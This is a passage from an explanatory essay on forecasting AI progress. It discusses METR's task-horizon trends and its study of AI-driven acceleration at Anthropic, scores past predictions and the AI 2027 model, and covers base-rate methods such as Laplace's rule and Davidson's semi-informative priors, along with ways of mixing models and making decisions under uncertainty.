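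METR estimated that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, it would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and growth without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez reports that METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as other explanations. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

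In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR gave these answers little weight because people had replied without much thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

The index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. One company's index can also accelerate even if the industry's best models are not improving any faster. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. OpenAI's own index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's index, though the two contain different tests. These figures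 provide little evidence that progress across the industry has doubled in speed.

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, it said it had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the November study as showing that Anthropic probably had. Both answers are compatible with the study's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

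Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

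Even full access would have left some questions open, since METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion is therefore only weak support for a one-year forecast and can't support a ten-year forecast.

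### How far ahead the data reach

The evidence that AI is improving is very strong. METR's horizons, Epoch's index and OpenAI's success rates on real tasks all rose during 2026, and the errors described above are too small to turn a rise of this size into a fall.

The recent rate is less certain. For well-defined software tasks, about four months is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time, and METR's 95% interval for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. That rate does not apply to reliability on real work, where growth may have been much slower, or to judgement, where nobody has measured a rate.

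Uncertainty about the growth rate matters much less over two years than over ten. The table starts from a task horizon of 16 hours and uses the three doubling times that METR has reported for different periods. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Time until one-month tasks | Task horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 22 months | 3,300 working years |
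| 131 days (since 2023) | 15 months | 2 million working years |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10 months | 18 billion working years |

For one-month tasks, the three rates give forecasts within a year of each other. These forecasts could still be wrong, because they assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty stays the same for tasks longer than 30 hours, but someone could check them fairly soon.

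Extending the trend for ten years does not give a usable forecast. The answers in the last column differ by a factor of more than five million, and nobody could set or time any of the tasks. The meaning of the measure becomes unclear much sooner. All of METR's original tasks were self-contained, whereas people doing a three-year project usually work with others and get advice from a manager. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need the same advice or could do the whole job alone, and says there is no right answer because METR had no tasks in which an AI works with a person.

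## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Researchers have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed, so those predictions can be scored, while a forecast for 2036 can't be yet. Some researchers expected far too much too soon, and others were surprised by how fast AI improved.

### Simon in 1965 and Hinton in 2016

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still cannot do all the work people can.

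Simon's evidence for his optimism came mostly from problems that a programmer could write down as symbols and rules, which made it a poor proxy for work in general. The Logic Theorist, a program that he and Newell had helped to write, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famously difficult work on logic. Few people can do that, so it was natural to expect that computers would soon do tasks that people find easier. But recognising a chair from an unusual angle, which a toddler can do, turned out to be much harder for a computer than proving theorems.

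In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015.

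Hinton's forecast about reading images was better than his advice about training radiologists. In 2017 a Stanford team announced a program that beat a small panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But such programs often did worse at other hospitals, and most looked for only a few conditions. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as advising doctors and supervising scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Employment figures show that a medical student who followed his advice would have given up a well-paid career for no good reason, though they don't measure whether AI reads scans better than people do.

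### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions). Four of its questions about AI had answers by the summer of 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
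| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030. If an event happens, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

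The same rapid improvement in language models caused all four of these misses, so they are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with clean electricity to get cheaper, and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air to grow, much faster than either did.

### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

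In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published it, his median had moved to 2028. The authors have said that 2027 was closer to their most likely year than to their median. The median is later because AI could arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today.

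A separate model supplied evidence that 2027 was plausible. It forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% task horizon, starting from 15 minutes in 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a fellow forecaster thought six weeks was enough.

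The method then split most of the probability about equally between two assumptions. Either each doubling takes as long as the last, or each takes 10% less time than the last. If *T* is the first doubling time, α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, and *n* is the number of doublings needed, the total time in the shrinking case is

time = (*T*/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

The table applies this formula to three thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. It also includes a shrinkage of 5%, which the paper did not use.

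| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10 | 45 months | 36 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 51 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 73 months | 44 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, extending the horizon from ten years to a million years takes only seven months. The total time for all doublings never exceeds *T*/α, which is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The choice between constant and shrinking doubling times therefore matters more than the threshold, even though Lifland and his colleague disagreed about the threshold by a factor of about 80.

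The full model added a few months for the coder to become cheap, then moved the dates earlier on the assumption that AI would speed up research even before it became a superhuman coder. The other method started from the date when AI would do nearly as well as possible on a set of research tasks, and added an estimate of how much longer AI would need before it could do real work at an AI company.

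### The objections and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code, objecting mainly to the shrinking doubling times. Because the curve reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon, even an AI limited to nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder before 2030. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

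A curve can be useful for a few years even if it gives absurd values outside them. But the model also fixed the shrinkage at 10% in every simulation while varying less important numbers, so the published range of dates left out uncertainty about the shrinkage. With a ten-year threshold, changing the shrinkage from 10% to 5% delays the coder's predicted arrival by 14 months.

The critic also thought the reasons given for shrinking doubling times were weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Suppose a company released two models 24 months apart, the older one seven months after finishing it and the newer one after one month. It finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than it looks from the release dates. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

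The forecasters kept their main argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite task horizon, which a horizon doubling at a constant rate would never reach. They also argued that very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at all long tasks together. They concluded that they should have given shrinking doubling times more weight than the original 45%.

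Their argument shows that growth must speed up at some point if AI is ever to beat people at every length of task, but not that this had begun by 2025 or that the right figure was 10% rather than 2%. METR's data were not enough to distinguish between such curves.

The critic also tested the model by running it backwards, and found that it fitted past data badly. The forecasters replied that a bug in the code had largely caused the poor fit. After they fixed it, the version with shrinking doubling times matched METR's earlier data much better, but the version with a constant doubling time matched them worse. They admitted that the better match was luck, because they had not tried a hindcast before publishing.

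In all, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs and the simpler method. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid $500 each to this critic and one other, and argued that revisions of this kind are normal in a new field. That is fair, but the median moved by 27 months without any news about AI. The model's range covered only uncertainty about AI, not the chance that the model itself was wrong, so it was bound to be too narrow.

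In December 2025, a new version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. The Japanese trade press reported a central date of May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence (一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). When one user changed a single setting in the new model so that every doubling of the task horizon needed the same increase in computing and improvement in algorithms, the model's date for automated coding became 2042.

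### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 a team of forecasters compared its AI scenario with events and estimated that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the team then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, between 2029 and 2032.

At two-thirds of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 36. That pace is an average, however, and progress was uneven. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had kept up fairly well, and AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but the extra speed that AI gave its developers was only 17% of the predicted amount. The whole second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so this shortfall should delay the later events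 by much more than a year.

The grades then improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated in August that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By November, based on METR's study of Anthropic, they believed that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue had also overtaken it. Naam argues that the scenario still greatly overestimates the length of research tasks AI can do inside real companies. The two sides are measuring different things, so the scenario could be too slow on one measure and too fast on another.

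### What the AI Futures Project forecasts now

In August 2026 three members of the project forecast when an *automated coder* would first exist. They defined this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
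|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

By then the project had come to distrust its original method. Lifland and colleagues write that nobody knows what task horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would do. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast today and an automated coder would make them *U* times as fast, then

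time = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for the doubling time. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This gives May 2028.

The formula is simpler than the old one and can't reach infinity, but the present speed-up is hard to measure. In a METR study, the speed-up was between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Using 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2030, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

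The task-horizon method, the speed-up method and a third method based on revenue all gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, though the agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down much. An AI researcher is superhuman, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

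METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also filtered the August model's simulations, keeping only those that had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and in these the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date deserves less trust than the others. The model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, which is a reason to suspect the model, but the filtered forecast keeps the model's structure and uses only its most extreme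 runs. If a rival model had given the speed-up a 30% chance, the observation would favour the rival by more than seven to one. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

The surprise may also be smaller than it seems. If the true overall acceleration was a factor of 1.3, the bottom of METR's plausible range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24. Outsiders can't narrow that range much without the evidence Anthropic withheld. The authors say they published quickly and the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change their main conclusions.

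Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, thinks their forecast is too aggressive. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Different definitions and real disagreements

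Other forecasts are for decades later, partly because they are about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, discusses a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Language models drafted the report and researchers checked it.

| Event | What it requires | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | November 2027 to January 2030 (August 2026) |
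| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | 2027 (November 2026) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 (2023 survey) |

An AI that can do all the work of an AI laboratory might still be unable to fix a boiler. Someone could therefore consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and machines that can do everything in 2047, although such a researcher would probably make those machines arrive sooner.

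The 69-year gap between the last two rows is harder to defend. Sarma and colleagues say it exists because full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. But both questions told people to consider what was feasible, not what companies would adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The gap is therefore mostly an effect of the wording, which suggests that many of the answers were not settled beliefs. Even for a single event, asking the question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

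Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, uses tests to define AI milestones. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass several tests, including a university admissions test in mathematics and one involving an old video game. A harder question also requires the system to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on thresholds like these have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. Clear tests make a question easier to settle, but a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a company.

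Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland work together, used the same definition of an automated coder and had seen much the same data. Yet Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by 2030, while Lifland was 90% sure only that it would arrive by 2070. They disagree about what will happen, particularly about how likely AI progress is to get stuck.

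### How far the medians have moved

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August 2026 it was November 2027, a shift of about two years in eight months. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. In the surveys of AI researchers, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

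A good forecaster should expect to change her mind when she learns something. How much she should expect to change it depends on how uncertain she is at the start, because for a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent,

(spread now)² = (spread after the news)² + (typical revision)²

Each spread here is a standard deviation. The remaining spread is averaged over the news the forecaster might receive, and the revision is the change in her average forecast. If her spread is 24 months and she expects it to shrink to 18 months over the next year, her forecast should typically move by about 16 months in that time. If forecasts like hers typically move by more than 24 months in a year, her intervals are too narrow.

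Kokotajlo's 80% interval in August ran for 39 months, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 months if the distribution is roughly normal. If revisions of two years were typical, an interval of that width would be far too narrow. One forecaster's few revisions can't show what is typical, and his interval may have been wider in December. But his revisions are a good reason to widen a three-year interval before relying on it. A three-year revision would be small relative to Lifland's 43-year interval.

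Repeated revisions in the same direction may be a sign that forecasters are updating too slowly, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should move that way now. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. This is weak evidence, since three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The longer drift towards earlier dates in surveys and on Metaculus is stronger evidence, though the people who answered also changed.

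### Early successes and later dates

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as a remarkable success, with some reason, since he wrote it before ChatGPT existed. He made errors in both directions, expecting AI to win at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022, and expecting a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared. This record is evidence that he understands AI better than most people, but it is weaker evidence for any particular date he predicts, because many people made predictions in 2021 and readers heard most about those who turned out to be right.

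*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the AI-2027 scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and concluded that it would be unwise to dismiss such scenarios. The post acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to check. They were also made only a few months ahead, since the scenario had come out in April.

A correct prediction supports a model only to the extent that rival models assigned the outcome a lower probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the fast scenario is right. The scenario gives a 90% chance that coding agents will improve within six months, and a slower forecast gives 80%. If the agents improve, her 20% should rise to only 22%. Five independent successes of this kind would raise it to 31%, or less if they shared a cause.

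Early data can't do more because the model's curves stay close together at first. One curve has a constant doubling time, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If both start with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the first reaches 95 minutes after a year and the second reaches 115. METR's measurements are too imprecise to tell these apart, so someone who checked the forecast then would find that both had done well and learn almost nothing about which to believe. After three years, the first curve reaches 64 hours and the second about five working years.

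In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the participants who did best on the questions with early answers did not share a distinctive view of the long-run risks, so their success did not settle the disagreement about those risks.

A better test is an event to which the rival forecasts give very different probabilities. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a falsifiable claim and gives it a chance of about 6%. Suppose someone else gives it 60%. If the claim comes true, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by ten to one, and if it doesn't, the first by a little more than two to one. Either result would be more informative than another year in which AI agents got better at coding, though neither would show how fast AI will improve in the 2030s.

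## Forecasting and deciding when the data cannot settle the question

Human-level AI has never existed, so a forecaster cannot calculate a base rate from past cases. She knows only that researchers have tried for decades without success. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn an unbroken run of results into a probability, and his method is the simplest way to start forecasting an event that has never happened.

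### Laplace's rule

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Someone who has seen the sun rise on three days out of three should not be certain that it will rise tomorrow. Similarly, three failed attempts do not prove that a fourth will fail.

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first attempt every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1), and the average chance of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). If *n* attempts have already failed, the chance that the next *k* will fail too is the ratio of these, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). Therefore

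chance of success within the next *k* attempts = *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. If we count each year since then as a failed attempt, *n* is 70 in 2026, and the chance of human-level AI within twenty years is 20/91, or 22%. A forecaster might prefer to start in 2012, when a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest set off the current wave of research. She would then count only 14 failures and get 20/35, or 57%.

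Both calculations use the same fact, that human-level AI has not arrived. The rule always gives about even odds that the wait will end within as many years as it has already lasted, much as Lindy's law does for the life of a trend. Someone who starts counting in 2012 therefore gets a higher probability of arrival by deciding that the previous 56 years are irrelevant. She may have good reasons to exclude those years, but they don't come from the rule.

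### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, attributes the problem with Laplace's rule to its starting assumption of a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, but very few ambitious research projects succeed that fast.

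The early forecasts also depend on how long an attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first decade would have been 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with monthly ones. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson agrees that the length of an attempt stops mattering after enough failures. Monthly attempts since 1956 still give a 22% chance of success in the twenty years from 2026. But he takes the absurd early forecasts as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

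His remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first attempt instead of accepting 50%. If that chance is 1/*N*, the simplest version of his formula is

chance of success within the next *k* attempts = *k*/(*n* + *k* + *N* − 1)

Laplace's rule sets *N* at 2. Setting *N* at 300 instead has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary failures to the record. Someone who used this value in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI within 299 years. The table applies the formula to the twenty years from 2026.

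| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 22% | 57% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The starting date hardly matters once the first-year chance is low, because a few dozen real failures add little to hundreds of imaginary ones. But the forecast then depends heavily on the first-year chance.

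Davidson estimates that chance from several reference classes. He lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields eventually achieved, after a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so he lowers the odds and assumes a 25% chance of success within a century, or about 1/300 a year. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. They provide his best data, but he considers them the least relevant class because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

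He also tried other definitions of an attempt. One counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, and another counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both have been growing fast, so these definitions put many more attempts in the coming years. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. He combined these definitions, with a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated 8%, though he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

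These figures deliberately leave out most of what people know about AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought leaving out the other evidence made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission now probably makes them too low. Forecasters can best use his 8% as a starting point and adjust it for what they know about actual systems.

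### Mixing rival models

A forecaster who does use the data on actual systems still has to choose a growth curve. The reanalysis of METR's data found several that fitted about equally well and gave very different dates for a task horizon of 125 years of human work. She does not have to pick one. She can give each model *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 100%, and calculate

chance by a given date = Σ *w*ᵢ × (chance by that date according to model *i*)

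The table does this for three of the curves, with probabilities estimated from the intervals in the reanalysis. The weights are illustrative. The fourth row is for models nobody has thought of, and its dates are a guess, deliberately spread widely.

| Model | Weight | By end of 2030 | By end of 2033 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | under 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Quadratic | 25% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
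| S-curve | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models not considered | 10% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Mixture | 100% | 23% | 68% | 71% |

The mixture's median is around August 2032, but it also leaves a 29% chance that AI won't reach this horizon by 2050.

Averaging the models' median dates would lose most of this information. The S-curve has no median date because it almost never reaches the horizon, so the average has to leave it out. The weighted average of the other two medians is July 2031. The straight line gives less than a 5% chance that AI will have reached the horizon by then, and the quadratic gives more than 90%. A company that planned for July 2031 would be using a date that neither model supports and ignoring the S-curve.

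The weights have to come from evidence other than METR's data, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the forecaster should check how much they change the forecast. If she moves 15 percentage points of weight from the S-curve to the straight line, the chance by the end of 2033 rises from 68% to 83%, but the chance by the end of 2030 stays at 23%. So people who disagree about a plateau can still agree about 2030.

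The weight for models not considered is the hardest to set, but leaving it out sets it to zero. All ten oil-price models that Draper examined missed the 1990 price, so a mixture of them would probably have been overconfident too.

The weights should change as results come in. Each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to what happened. An example from Davidson, updated here to 2026, shows that this can have surprising effects. Suppose someone in 1956 put 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The rule gave only a 1 in 71 chance of seventy years without AGI, so its weight would have fallen to 5% by now, and the chance of AGI in the next twenty years would be about 1%. If she had used a first-year chance of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, seventy years without AGI would have been unsurprising. That model would have kept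 70% of the weight, and the chance of AGI would be about 7%. Starting with the more pessimistic model leads to a higher forecast today because the failures so far count less against it.

### Near-term tests

To change the weights on competing models quickly, a forecaster needs a result that the models disagree about and that will arrive soon. She can find one by calculating when their predictions will differ by more than the measurement error. The two curves in the *AI 2027* model are too close to tell apart after one year. After two years, the curve with a constant doubling time reaches 10 hours and the one with shrinking doubling times reaches 38 hours. METR's usual intervals around these values would barely overlap, so two years is about the earliest that a single measurement could be a useful test.

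Even then, a supporter of the losing curve can often adjust it to fit the result. A constant doubling time of 3.3 months, instead of 4.5, also gives a horizon of 38 hours after two years. To prevent this, forecasters have to write down their numbers in advance or wait for another result. After three years, the adjusted curve would give a horizon of about three working months, and the other curve five working years. By then, however, METR might have no tasks long enough to test this.

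Other tests fail because their questions leak into the models' training data. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have found this with widely used tests. A high score may then show only that a model has seen the answers. They suggest adding new questions every month, generating questions during the test, or keeping some questions secret.

A fair test can also be irrelevant to the long run. In 1960 a forecaster could have correctly predicted the next few airspeed records without learning when people would stop setting new ones.

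### Conditional forecasts

A government can know that an event has a 20% chance without knowing whether it can do anything about it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend forecasts that depend on stated conditions, such as different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2036 a 60% chance if governments leave AI companies alone, and a 20% chance if they agree to slow AI down. She gives such an agreement a 25% chance. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Someone who trusts her knowledge of AI but not her knowledge of politics can keep the 60% and the 20% and change only the chance of an agreement. However, it is easy to misquote a conditional forecast by leaving out the condition. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 dates assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as they could, and quoting the dates without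 that assumption makes the forecasters sound more certain of an early arrival than they were.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If governments reach no agreement, nobody will ever find out whether the 20% was reasonable.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose that, without a slowdown, AI would arrive in 2030 in half of all possible futures and in 2045 in the other half. In the fast futures, governments become alarmed and agree to a slowdown, which delays AI until 2034. In the slow ones, they see no need. An accurate conditional forecast would then give 2034 with an agreement and 2045 without one. A careless minister might conclude that a slowdown brings AI forward by 11 years, when the slowdown actually delays AI by four. To learn what a policy would do, she has to ask how the same future would unfold with and without it. That question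 is much harder to answer because nobody can observe both versions.

### Should anyone act on a weak model?

The *AI 2027* forecasters acknowledged several of the mistakes the computational physicist found in their model. The two sides disagreed more deeply about whether people should use such a model to make decisions.

The critic accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people treating one as rigorous research and planning their lives around it. The critic thought that a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and that this one had neither. To show how little the data ruled out, the critic drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's results, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of those results. The curves' forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to about ten years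 away, or never. METR's series had only 11 points at the time, and some versions of the model had more adjustable parameters than that. Readers who see a detailed simulation may think its authors measured the uncertainty, when they mostly guessed it.

A reader who sided with the critic added that a bad model can be worse than none. In 2010 two economists published a paper that linked high public debt with much slower growth, and politicians used it to argue for spending cuts. Three years later, other economists reported several problems with it, including a spreadsheet formula that left out five countries. Without the paper's precise-looking numbers, the politicians would have had a weaker case.

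The forecasters' best argument is that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Eli Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to attend law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a whole career. If she ignores AGI because it is speculative, she is in effect assuming that it is far away. If she avoids all costly commitments because the future is uncertain, she is assuming that it may be close. The forecasters think that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They also point out that publishing their model allowed critics to correct it, which they couldn't have done with a hunch.

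Lifland's example also shows that a decision may not need a precise forecast. Suppose the degree leaves the student $450,000 better off if she gets to use it, and $150,000 worse off if AI makes it worthless first. Going to law school is the better bet as long as the chance of AI making the degree worthless is below

450,000/(450,000 + 150,000) = 75%

She can go whether she thinks that chance is 10% or 50%. A weak model would be dangerous only if it pushed her estimate above 75%, and she should then find out which of its assumptions was responsible before acting on the estimate.

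The critic advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding any that would be disastrous if the forecast were badly wrong. The forecasters largely agreed, but replied that nobody can follow this advice without at least a rough idea of the probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years is extremely uncertain and gives it a 2% chance of arriving in the next twenty, while someone who gives even a little weight to the AI companies' own forecasts is also uncertain but has much more reason to prepare. This reply seems right, but it doesn't justify relying on the *AI 2027* model alone. The model is more useful as one model in a mixture, with a small enough weight that a mistake in it would not decide the outcome.

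### Decisions that work either way

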